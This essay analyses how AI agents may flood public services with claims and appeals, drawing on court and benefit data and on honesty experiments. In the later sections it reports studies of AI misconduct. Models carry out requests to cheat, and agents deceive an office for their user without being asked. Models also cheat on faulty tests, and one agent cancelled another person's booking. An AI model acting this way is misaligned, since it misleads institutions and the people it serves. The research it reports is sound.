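Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the British government's digital service, tried this on his own council tax, a local tax based on a home's value band. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, he describes asking an agent called OpenClaw whether his band was fair. It reported that the band was higher than all his neighbors' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there. He believes it would otherwise have collected floor areas and past sale prices, written an appeal and filed it, and that this would have taken him one click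 and cost about 12 pence.

If an AI agent can file an application for a few cents, even claims with little chance of success become worth making. A household that would not spend $20 of effort on a 3 percent chance of $400 would spend a few cents on it. An office that still checks every application may then correctly refuse nearly all the new ones but have far more to read.

### The evidence for agentic flooding

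The August 2026 paper by Schmitz and colleagues is the broadest survey of whether this is already happening. They coined the term "agentic flooding", which can mean more requests (quantitative flooding) or longer and more complicated ones (qualitative flooding). They count ordinary chatbots with web search as agents, so the term suggests more autonomy than most of their cases involve.

They searched 12 countries for examples in 13 areas of government, from benefits and health to courts and freedom of information. A language model proposed 2,288 services that might be affected, and Schmitz removed 78 of them. For the rest, language models searched the web, filled in a standard record and reviewed it, up to five times. Schmitz then checked each record that the model recommended keeping or dropping.

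Each case needed a plausible way in which AI made the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a government source or reputable outside source that had publicly blamed AI. Only 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions, fewer than 4 percent of the original candidates.

Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases, or 69 percent. In the other 26, only outside sources such as newspapers or professional journals did. In 87 percent of cases, the cause was a language model producing legally sophisticated text. Requests became more complex in 90 percent of cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Half the cases showed both changes, and eight showed an increase in number alone.

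An office that pays on a claimant's word is more exposed to a rise in the number of claims than to longer claims. Only nine of the dataset's 84 cases concerned benefits and social protection, compared with 19 in courts and legal services. The dataset therefore mostly covers complaints, lawsuits and objections, in which people argue for something, and has much less on the short forms where people state that they qualify.

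That imbalance may partly reflect what officials can notice. They may suspect a chatbot wrote a 40-page letter full of invented precedents, but a ticked box or a three-word answer looks the same whether a person or an agent supplied it. An agent could therefore file thousands of short claims, and the only sign would be a rise in the total, which officials might attribute to a weak economy. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of agents working through government websites on their own, but their method was poorly suited to finding it.

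They also note that the dataset contains only cases in which someone suspected AI, so it cannot show how common flooding is. Only 25 cases come with figures for demand over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the paper does not estimate how much of any increase AI caused. Schmitz said in Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* that the true number of affected services is probably higher. That is reasonable, because many services have no spokesperson willing to blame AI.

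Their strongest argument is that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. This is persuasive about AI-written text, which officials read every day. It is less persuasive about what is causing the rising numbers. Officials in different countries could make the same mistake there, because they read similar news stories about AI and because blaming chatbots is easier than admitting that their agency has been refusing more valid claims.

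Evidence published since August fits the pattern of longer requests and, in some places, more of them. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian investigation from November, reports that complaints to British councils used to be about two pages long and most are now around ten times as long. Freedom of information requests to Transport for London reached a record, though only 5 percent above the previous peak. Employment tribunals received 14,000 new claims from individuals between April and June, 28 percent more than a year earlier. Loosemore adds that appeals against decisions on British benefits have risen by more than 60 percent since 2022. The number of appeals also depends on how many claims the department decides and how many it refuses, so a comparison of two years is weak evidence of AI's effect.

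### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over unemployment benefits, basic income support, disability and health insurance. They provide the best evidence that AI is bringing in more cases as well as longer ones, partly because they publish figures often.

In an ordinary case, the court reviews a decision an agency has already made. In an urgent case, it can order a temporary payment while the main dispute continues. According to WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*, a news agency report with figures from the German Association of Judges, ordinary cases in Germany rose by 10 percent in 2025, to more than 263,500, and urgent cases rose by 47 percent, to almost 40,000.

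The increase then became steeper. In Lower Saxony, urgent applications rose from 1,495 in the first half of 2025 to 3,083 in the first half of 2026, while ordinary claims rose by 21 percent, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026). Lioba Huss, vice-president of the state's higher social court, attributes most of the rise to AI. She says chatbots often advise people to go to court and then write pages of general law with little about the person's own case, although the outcome usually depends on details such as how the agency calculated a payment. In Bavaria, urgent cases more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Landessozialgerichts-Präsidentin kritisiert Klageflut aufgrund von KI*.

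Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, explains in taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* that these courts are so exposed partly because, with few exceptions, they charge no fees and require no lawyer. A claimant who loses also does not have to pay the agency's costs. Few lawyers want the work, because it pays badly, and one claimant approached 25 without finding any who would take his case. The main obstacle was therefore the difficulty of writing a claim alone, which a chatbot removes. The judges must also investigate the facts themselves, so they have to read all of a submission even if most of it is useless. Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of more than 4,000 pages.

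Much of this fits the theory of ordeals, but other things changed at the same time. UA.News' *德国社会法院受理与人工智能相关申诉激增* (2026), which summarizes a Deutsche Welle report, quotes a spokesman for the social courts in Berlin and Brandenburg. He called AI one factor in a 28 percent rise in cases and also pointed to tighter sanctions on unemployed people. In Bavaria, health insurance disputes rose by 37 percent, which higher contributions might explain but benefit sanctions would not.

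Nobody has measured the share of filings that AI wrote. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label AI-written texts, so judges rely on their own experience. They suspect AI in a considerable share of filings about basic income support, especially from claimants without a lawyer, but their impressions vary by field of law. According to a Bundestag document, the federal government told parliament that it had no concrete findings on whether AI-written filings were increasing in other kinds of courts. AI probably explains a large part of the rise in urgent cases, as the courts say, given how fast cases rose and the texts judges are reading, but the exact share is unknown.

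The strain also varies. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president attributes a jump in urgent cases largely to AI. Yet the court's backlog grew by only 4.4 percent in 2025, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. German social courts as a whole had some spare capacity after years of falling demand. VdK (2026), which represents benefit claimants, calculates that new cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024. But Duisburg's figures end before the steeper growth of 2026, and Fuchsloch says that ordinary cases now wait longer because judges must handle urgent ones first.

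### Brazil's medical certificates

Brazil's temporary disability benefit is a closer example of unverified claims, because the surge there is in evidence submitted to get a payment. Through a system called Atestmed, a sick worker uploads a doctor's certificate instead of attending a medical examination. A government medical examiner then decides from the documents alone. The agency is relying on a file that the claimant supplies and that software can imitate, though this isn't strictly self-attestation, since a doctor has to sign the certificate.

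São Carlos Agora's *Novo Atestmed amplia prazo de afastamento e agiliza concessão de benefícios* (2026) describes how the government expanded the system in March 2026. It raised the maximum length of a benefit granted this way from 60 to 90 days and let claimants state when their symptoms began and describe what keeps them from working. Anyone who wants an extension must see an examiner in person. The ministry expects that the longer limit will save more than 500,000 people a year from needing an immediate visit to an examiner.

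Schmitz and colleagues include this benefit because people have tried to obtain it with AI-generated medical certificates. The case is one of the few in their dataset that involve bad faith, and they classify it as a change in the complexity of claims rather than in their number.

The forgeries began before AI played any visible part. In early 2024, Gazeta's *Entenda nova inteligência artificial do INSS para detectar fraude em atestados* reported on a police investigation into certificates with the same doctor's stamp but four different styles of handwriting. The doctor did not work at the hospital named on them and did not know that anyone was using her details. Later that year, Findes' *Informe Estrategico* (2024), from an industry federation, relayed a complaint by Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine that dropping the examination had increased the number of requests and encouraged an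 explosion of websites selling false certificates. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping examinations, but the complaint is plausible. The government had made claiming much easier, so any later rise in claims cannot be due to chatbots alone.

By July 2026 the system was approving 60 to 65 percent of requests, which the ministry told Perillier (2026) was close to the rate for examinations in person. A large number of successful forgeries might have pushed the rate higher, but wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals can also offset each other and leave the average similar. The ministry had just restricted access to the new system for 167 of its 3,560 examiners after finding signs that they had improperly refused claims. So some people were applying with forged papers, while others in the same program may have been refused despite having genuine ones.

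### When the new claimants have a right to the money

Many people who write about flooding argue that most of the extra demand is legitimate. They say agents mainly help people who already qualified, and that budgets fail because they counted on those people not claiming. Loosemore argues that bad design restrains demand for many public services more than the law does. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organization TNO, makes a similar point about services that governments plan around an expected level of use. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does this openly by basing its benefit forecasts on how many people have claimed in the past.

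Honest demand has room to grow, as the number of eligible Americans who go without food stamps suggests. Perfil's *Los derechos sobrevivían porque nadie los reclamaba*, an opinion column, puts unclaimed benefits in Britain at up to £24 billion a year. It also reports that health lawsuits in one federal court in Argentina rose from 1,130 in 2011 to 5,474 in 2018, before chatbots could write a lawsuit. Nine in ten asked for treatment or medicine that insurers already had to cover. These figures are second-hand, but the Argentine case shows that claims can surge because an institution refuses what it owes.

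German courts provide a rough test. Fuchsloch says that some people who file with AI win extra benefits or stop a cut, but clearly not the majority. Most claimants did not win before the surge either. In Saxony, claimants won at least partly in 26.05 percent of urgent rulings in 2024 and 24.42 percent in 2025, according to the state's press service, Medienservice Sachsen. Sächsisches Landessozialgericht's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* (2026) reports that filings in the state rose over that period for the first time in a long while. If urgent rulings had grown by 47 percent, as urgent cases did nationally, and every additional claimant had lost, the success rate would have dropped to about 18 percent.

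The small decline therefore suggests that the new claimants had cases almost as good as the old ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because Saxony's urgent cases may have grown by less than the national figure, the success rate had been as high as 37.3 percent in 2022, and the rulings leave out cases that ended in a settlement or a withdrawal. But the small decline counts against the idea that nearly all the extra filings are worthless.

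Holger Lange of VdK says in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* that people use AI to find their way through complicated law, not to paralyze the courts. He opposes court fees for that reason, but the justice ministers of the German states are considering such a fee, taz reports.

The legitimate-demand reply is strongest for complicated programs with many eligible people who never apply. An ordinary claimant has to learn the rules for a single payment. A criminal group that files hundreds of claims can learn them once and reuse the answers, so it needed little effort per claim even before agents existed. An agent should therefore save the honest claimant more effort than it saves the group. It saves very little on a tick-box form like the one for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which identity thieves exploited without language models.

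The reply leaves out people who are neither entitled nor dishonest. Chatbots seem to encourage many of them to file claims anyway. If such a person sues, the state loses some of a judge's time before the case is dismissed, but if the same person attests to meeting a condition and the office pays before checking, the state loses the whole payment. Over-optimistic advice is therefore a greater risk to a program that relies on self-attestation than to a court.

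Whether agents strengthen or weaken the case for paying first depends on which grow faster, eligible claims or false ones. Suppose a program pays $1,000 to each claimant, and 60,000 of the 100,000 eligible people apply, along with 3,000 false claimants. The false-claim rate is then 4.8 percent. If agents help 30,000 more eligible people apply and false claims stay the same, the rate falls to 3.2 percent and self-attestation looks safer. At the 14 percent break-even rate from the earlier example, false claims would then have to rise almost fivefold, to about 14,650, before checking first became cheaper.

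But the 30,000 new claimants also add $30 million in unbudgeted costs. If the legislature provides the money, the program helps more of the people it was meant for. If it refuses, and the office keeps paying $1,000 per claim until the money runs out, every false claim takes a payment from someone who qualifies. Under the earlier assumptions for a fund that can run out, the break-even rate drops to 9.5 percent, so the office does better by checking first once false claims slightly more than triple, to about 9,450.

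## Why most people claim honestly, and what delegating the claim does to that

If an agent removes most of the effort of applying, preventing false claims depends more on people's reluctance to lie. Economists describe this reluctance as a lying cost, which is what a person loses, in their own eyes or other people's, by making a false statement, apart from any legal penalty. On the street where 60 of 100 households qualify for help with heating bills, suppose the charity pays $300 to anyone who asks. A household that doesn't qualify won't claim if lying would feel as bad as losing $500, but will if it would feel only as bad as losing $50.

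### How much people lie when nobody can catch them

Researchers usually measure people's reluctance to lie with the die-roll task. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied, but an honest group would report about as many ones as sixes, so a surplus of sixes indicates that some people lied.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016; final version 2019) is a meta-study of 90 studies of this kind, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, honest reports would earn about 50 cents on average, and people who always lied would earn the full dollar. Participants earned an average of 62 cents, so they passed up about three-quarters of the possible gain from lying. This held when researchers raised the payoff 500-fold or asked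 for up to 50 reports in a row. People behaved much the same in the dozen or so studies where the money came from another participant.

The three researchers then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more for one of two results. When the share of truly high-paying draws rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points, because a false report stands out less when most true reports look the same. In another experiment, a computer recorded the draw, so the researchers could later see who had lied. Participants exaggerated less, even though nobody could link a lie to a name or punish it. Leading people to expect more cheating from others made no difference. Of the many explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered, only two passed all the tests,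 and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

The urn result is a problem for disaster relief. On a street where nearly every house flooded, a false claim of flood damage looks like the true ones, so the wish to look honest does little to prevent it. These are also the places where an agency is most likely to pay before it inspects.

The meta-study excludes experiments in which people could choose whether to take part after learning the rules. But aid claimants choose to apply, and those who mind lying least have the most reason to. The sums in the experiments are also far smaller than a disaster grant, even after a 500-fold increase. The three-quarters figure is therefore better evidence about people in general than about those who apply for a particular grant.

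### A Mexican program where claimants lied in both directions

Claimants in Mexico's Oportunidades program were much less truthful. The program paid poor families around $30 a month on average if their children went to school and the family kept up its clinic visits. When it reached the cities in 2002, applicants went to a registration office and answered questions about their home and possessions. A formula turned the answers into a poverty score, and officials visited the homes of applicants whose scores showed they were poor enough. Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, compared the answers with what the visitors saw.

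*Mexico's Oportunidades*, the Wilson Center's account of a talk the two economists gave, reports that about 80 percent of people who owned a vehicle hid it, as did about 73 percent of those with a gas boiler or a telephone. The economists had expected this kind of lying. But nearly 40 percent of people without a toilet claimed to have one, as did about 30 percent of those without a gas stove or running water and a quarter of those without a concrete floor. These answers made the family look less poor and could cost it the money.

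Martinelli and Parker attribute the inflated answers to embarrassment. They estimate that the shame of lacking something is proportional to the share of households that own it, which would explain why people claimed to have toilets when they didn't. When more money was at stake, applicants hid more of what they owned and were less likely to claim things they lacked.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates how many vehicle owners lied. Martinelli (2009), in *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres*, explains that officials visited only applicants who had first scored as eligible. Owners who admitted to having a car were more likely to be rejected at the office, so no official visited to record their honest answer. A family that falsely claimed to have a toilet and a concrete floor could also be rejected as too well-off, and without a visit nobody would correct the mistake. Martinelli considers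 these exclusion errors more worrying, because a visit can at least catch people who hide what they own.

Even with that allowance, a lot of people lied when the questions were about their own possessions and the money was worth more than a quarter of a typical family's spending. They knew, or could have found out, that an official might come to the house. Perhaps many felt poor enough to deserve the payment and saw the questions as an obstacle, an excuse that people reporting a die roll don't have.

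An agent could reduce the lies people tell out of embarrassment. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2026), in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, find that people who receive welfare are more likely to deny it in surveys when fewer of their neighbors receive it, and that the stigma weakens when others are less able to see that they receive it. A mother who won't tell a clerk that she has no toilet may well tell a program on her phone. If the agent passes that on, she gets money she would otherwise have missed.

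### What happens when a machine makes the report

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people stay honest when they don't make the false statement themselves, by having them play the die-roll task through a machine. In the first study, 597 people reported ten rolls and earned one cent per point, so an honest player could expect about 35 cents and someone who reported all sixes would get 60.

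In one group, people reported their own die rolls, and about 95 percent were honest. In another, people wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each number on the die. To cheat, they had to write that, say, a two should be reported as a six. About 75 percent were honest, a drop the researchers had not expected.

Another group chose the machine's training data from three records of earlier reports. In one record the player had been honest, in another the player had sometimes exaggerated, and in the third the player had always claimed a six. About half chose the honest record. The last group set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", which let them gain from a lie without having to say what the lie was. Only about 15 percent of this group were honest.

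In a second study, 801 people could choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. About half delegated, whichever kind of machine they had, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. So the cheating did not come from forcing people to use a machine they didn't want.

The table shows what these rates would mean for the heating charity if all 60 households that qualify applied and the other 40 all wanted the money.

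| How the household makes its claim | Share who stay honest | False claims | False claims as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the facts itself | 95% | 2 | 3% |
| Tells the agent exactly what to state | 75% | 10 | 14% |
| Picks examples for the agent to copy | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Gives the agent a goal | 15% | 34 | 36% |

With a $1,000 payment and a slow check, the break-even rate was 14 percent. On these figures, such a charity could comfortably pay before checking if people filled in the form themselves, but would do better to check first if people gave agents a goal.

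These rates don't predict how often people would lie on real aid claims. The players stood to gain about a quarter, signed nothing, had no bills to pay, and had no institution to fear or feel sorry for. Many of the players not counted as honest cheated only partly, whereas a household either qualifies for heating aid or doesn't. The order of the rows is more useful than the numbers, because players were randomly assigned to the conditions and the differences are large. Telling an agent "get me everything you can" is close to setting the dial. If the agent instead asks the claimant when she last worked, she has to tell any lie herself.

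Most people instruct agents in ordinary sentences, and the later studies covered this too. In one, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, some meant for a person and some for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people wrote explicit rules. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. In a tax game, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 percent, a small difference.

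### Who carries out a request to cheat

The human agents often refused requests for full cheating, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that people carried out 42 percent of these requests in the die-roll task and OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93 percent.

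In the tax game, players earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. People complied with 26 percent of requests to cheat fully, and GPT-4 complied with 61 percent. This game is closer to an aid claim, because a false statement takes money from someone in need. But it tests whether people will hide money they have earned, which they may find easier to justify than claiming money they have no right to.

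A caseworker or relative who fills in a form for someone can refuse to lie for them. If 100 people ask for a thorough lie and the die-roll rates apply, human helpers would make 42 false claims and GPT-4 would make 93. People who have always filled in their own forms don't lose this check by delegating to an AI, because they never had a helper who could refuse.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the machines refuse, using three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting in this task was dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting in it. They placed each message either in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

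The flat prohibition at the end of the request worked best in both games, but some models still complied. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly refused under all six arrangements, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were harder to deter. In the tax game, every arrangement reduced cheating except the task-specific reminder in the system prompt, which had no clear effect. The strongest safeguard is hard to use widely because someone has to write a prohibition for each kind of form and add it to requests from users who don't want it.

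GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2024, and newer tests have had mixed results. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested models with a chief executive's order to cover up fraud and violent crime. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused in all ten runs, while Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed in all ten and DeepSeek v3.2 in nine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every time, although it had complied with 98 percent of requests to cheat fully at dice. The seriousness of the act seems to matter a great deal, and moving the last day of a job by a month is probably closer to cheating at dice than to covering up a violent crime.

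Tests from autumn 2026 mostly measure whether agents cheat on their own tasks without a user asking them to. *CheatBench* (2026) reports cheating rates from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but didn't end it, and one model cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models were given coding tasks with a faulty test that honest code could not pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. Yet when the same models were given 200 written dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut. An aid agency would therefore learn very little by asking a model whether it would falsify a claim. None of these tests repeats the dice or tax game, so it is unknown whether current models would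 still comply as often as GPT-4 did.

### Agents that mislead without being asked

An agent may also mislead an office on its user's behalf when the user has asked only for help. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents assign jobs for the employees they represent. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must each take one of two jobs, one of which means working with Bob. Both women have told friends in private messages that they refuse to work with him because he has harassed them, and their agents can read those messages. Each agent is told only to handle the staffing without waiting for approval, and a standing rule forbids it to reveal what its employee shared in private.

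Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking what the real obstacle is. An agent that wants to keep Alice away from Bob can give a false reason, reveal the true one, refuse to explain, or give in.

The main analysis covers 140 agents running on seven open-weight models. Of the 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, though nobody had told any of the agents to deceive. Forty-one contradicted something they had read, for example by claiming that Alice was well prepared for the other job when she had written that she wasn't. Another 66 cited something true, such as Alice's wish to learn, as if it were the reason. Most of the other 28 declined to explain.

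Eight of the 41 false claims were complete inventions. Most began with a fact about Alice's past work and drew a conclusion that the agent had reason to know was wrong. In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent admitted in its written reasoning that the claim was false before sending the message, and in 18 of those it then talked itself out of the doubt. When the researchers added the instruction "never lie on Alice's behalf" to a stricter version of the test, about 30 of 100 agents made false claims, about as many as without it. The number that did so without first admitting the falsehood rose from 9 to 16. Taraz and colleagues call this a small effect, but an instruction that makes agents admit fewer of their lies without reducing the lying would make the problem harder to detect.

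The cook from the flooded restaurant could put her agent in a similar position. If it can read her messages, it may find the July warning that her job would end in September. The agent could then give only the flood on the form as the reason she is out of work, without the cook deciding to leave anything out.

Several features of the experiment make deception more likely than it would be on the cook's form. The researchers made it impossible for Alice's and Carol's agents both to succeed, kept the agents from passing the decision to someone else, and gave them a sympathetic reason for secrecy. They tested a single scenario and do not claim that their rates apply elsewhere. An agent filling in the cook's form could usually stop and ask her. But agencies also press for reasons, and claimants also have private matters that an agent might treat as confidential. When the researchers removed the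 confidentiality rule, the share of agents that did not deceive rose from 20 to 38 percent, because more of them told the truth about Bob.

Scarcity may make misleading statements more common, though the evidence is weaker. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. About 12.6 percent of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. The odds were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. If 12 in 100 emails contained such content when the sender had enough stock, about 18 in 100 would when stock was low.

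A language model classified the emails, and the result depends on which model is used. With either of two replacements, the odds ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4, and the statistical uncertainty was large enough to include no effect. Counting only the emails that all three models flagged reduced the ratio to 1.10. Falling revenue, another kind of pressure, had no detectable effect. The study is also observational, so agents with little stock may simply have been in more complicated situations.

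The vending agents were in a very different position from an agent claiming aid for a family that has run out of money. They were short of stock for their own businesses, and they were writing to rivals rather than to an office that would rely on a signed form. At most, the result is a reason to test whether an agent's claims become less accurate when it knows that its user is desperate or that a fund is about to close.

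How the false statements came about may be more useful for aid offices. False claims about payments were common in the emails, and the agent could have checked all 137 of them against its bank record. In 73 percent of cases, it had looked at the record within the previous simulated day. Explicit intent to deceive rarely appeared in the reasoning behind false factual claims. The main classifying model found it in none of 131 cases, and the two replacements found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105, although all three could see only summaries of the reasoning. In Propel's food-stamp test, agents likewise filled in a missing Social Security number with a guess. If neither the claimant nor the agent notices that a statement is false, the claimant's reluctance to lie can't prevent it.

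### What a signature does, and who answers for the agent

Institutions try to deter lying by making claimants sign their statements. In the United States, 28 U.S.C. § 1746 gives a written declaration made under penalty of perjury the same force as a sworn one. The perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1621, covers anyone who willfully signs as true something material that they do not believe. A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a material false statement to a federal agency, even without an oath.

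An honest mistake is therefore not perjury, though the claimant may still have to repay the money. Signing also prompts her to consider whether the statement is true, and makes it hard for her to say later that she never meant it seriously.

Software can't commit perjury, because these laws apply to people and organizations, but an agent's claim will normally count as the claimant's own. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The official commentary counts the actions of a person's "electronic agent" as that person's acts, and the act defines the term broadly enough to cover a program that runs without anyone reviewing each step. If the cook has an agent apply for her, she probably can't disown the application just because the software submitted it.

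Who repays the money is a simpler question than who has committed a crime. Federal food-stamp regulations hold the household liable if its authorized representative gives wrong information and the state pays too much as a result. They also let the state seek repayment from a representative who caused the overpayment. So when Intuit named itself as its users' authorized representative in 2015, it took on a role that could carry some liability. A company that only supplies a general-purpose agent has not accepted that role, and its liability is much less settled.

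Criminal liability usually depends on what the claimant knew. In the Propel test, both agents ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal statement. If she had been a real person who never saw the form, a prosecutor would struggle to show that she knowingly lied, even though the declaration said she had read everything. But she couldn't protect herself by deliberately not looking, because American courts treat willful blindness as knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the Supreme Court described the two usual conditions: the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Someone who suspects that her agent is inflating her wages and tells it not to show her the form might meet both.

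Setting a goal for an agent offers the same sort of distance as the dial did in the experiment, and the law takes some of that distance into account. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, a person who willfully causes someone else to do an act that would be a crime is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. Britain's Social Security Administration Act 1992 covers a person who dishonestly causes or allows false information to reach the benefits office. It also sets a small civil penalty for a claimant who negligently gives wrong information, fails to take reasonable steps to correct it and is overpaid as a result. The negligence penalty is a better fit for a claimant who trusted her agent and never read the form.

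This doesn't settle cases where the agent goes beyond what its user wanted. Taraz and colleagues mention an Australian who asked in August 2026 whether his agent could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent canceled another member's booking, which he had not asked for and could not undo. In an aid program, the user might have to repay what such an agent obtained, but he would not have made a dishonest decision for the threat of prosecution to deter.

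A signature also does less to encourage honesty if an agent gives it for the claimant. A person who ticks the box herself has at least a moment to reconsider, and she loses that moment when the agent ticks it, even though the office receives the same form. Requiring claimants to confirm the important facts themselves would restore it, but would use up some of the time the agent saved.

### Could honest agents solve the problem?

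If every agent refused to deceive an office for its user, delegation could make claims more honest than they are now. The largest developers have published rules that discourage such deception, but the rules differ.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The 2025 version of the *Model Spec* separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Its honesty rule is a default and is mainly about not misleading the user. A request to invent a job for a benefit claim is more likely to fall under the rules against helping with illegal acts. Those rules are much more useful when the user says the claim is false than when he doesn't mention it.

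The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes, among its standards of good professional conduct, not deceiving third parties on behalf of the person Claude works for. It also says that Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, including by creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. As written, this covers leaving out the cook's notice of dismissal. But the same document limits its honesty rules to Claude's own sincere assertions and exempts persuasive writing that a user requests. A statement that the agent drafts and the cook signs could count as the agent's own assertion or as persuasive writing for the cook.

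The written rules did not predict behavior well in the staffing experiment. Four of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 5 made false claims and 11 more gave misleading reasons, while 11 of 20 running on GPT-5.6 Sol did neither. This is not a reliable ranking, because there were so few runs and hidden reasoning made misleading answers harder to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in a variant that offered a ready-made excuse. A colleague asked Alice for a meeting at the same hour as Bob's, and in 8 of 10 runs her agent presented the colleague's meeting as fixed, although it could be moved.

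*Four Bridges* (2026) points to the same instability. In this game, some agents know which room is deadly and can warn the others or mislead them. The deception rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Opus 5 and two other models, and models from the same developer differed widely. Because the game allows deception as a move, its results are little evidence of how agents would fill out benefit forms. Still, an office could not assume an agent's claims would be accurate because of who developed it or because it behaved well on one test.

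A larger weakness is that users can choose another agent. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Someone whose agent refuses to lie can try a competitor or run an open-weight model at home, where no company can enforce a rule.

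Suppose 20 of the 40 ineligible households on the heating street ask an agent to file a false claim, and half of them have an agent that refuses. If those 10 households give up, the charity receives 10 false claims among 70, or 14 percent. If half of them switch to a more willing agent, it receives 15 among 75, or 20 percent. Honest agents still help, because some people won't bother to switch and others will reconsider. They help least against organized fraud, because the operator can deliberately choose software that won't object.

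An honest agent also depends on its user being honest. If it asks the cook when she last worked, it passes on whatever she tells it. It could check her messages for contradictions, but then it would be investigating the person it works for, and many users would turn that feature off.

An aid office could try to supply the safeguard itself by writing on its online form that agents must not misstate anything. But Köbis and colleagues found that a specific prohibition worked best as part of the user's request, and a notice on a website is not part of that request. OpenAI lists malicious instructions hidden in websites among the things that can mislead an agent, so developers have good reason to make agents wary of instructions they find on a page. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents would follow an aid office's warning.

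The office has more control over its questions. An open question such as "Why are you out of work?" makes it easy to give a selective answer, and the staffing experiment suggests that agents give selective answers more readily than they invent facts. If the office asks "Had your employer already told you that this job would end?", the cook and her agent can only tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie. In the experiment, a direct yes-or-no question was one of the things that led agents to reveal the real reason they had been hiding.

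## Why checks after payment deter less as claims multiply

A claimant who is willing to lie, and whose agent is willing to help, may still hold back for fear of a later check. An office that pays first and checks later relies on that fear. But it can do only a limited number of checks, so each new claim lowers the chance that it will check any particular one.

### What a false claim is worth

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated a potential offender as someone who compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished. On this view, an authority can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each more heavily.

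In Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), an investor can learn what a business earned only by paying for an inspection. The investor does best to inspect only when the owner reports earnings too low to cover what he owes, because an owner gains nothing by overstating them. Townsend also showed that inspecting a random share of those low reports can be better than inspecting all of them. In an aid program, every claim is a request for money, so every claim might be worth checking, and the office audits a share of them.

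Let a be the audit rate, the share of claims that the office checks after paying. B is the payment, F is the penalty on top of repaying it, c is the application cost and m is the lying cost. An ineligible person who cares about the average outcome files a claim if:

(1 − a)B − aF > c + m

The left side is the expected gain. The person keeps B if there is no audit, and otherwise returns B and pays F. If the office can do K audits, receives N claims, and chooses which to audit at random, each claim has a K/N chance of being audited.

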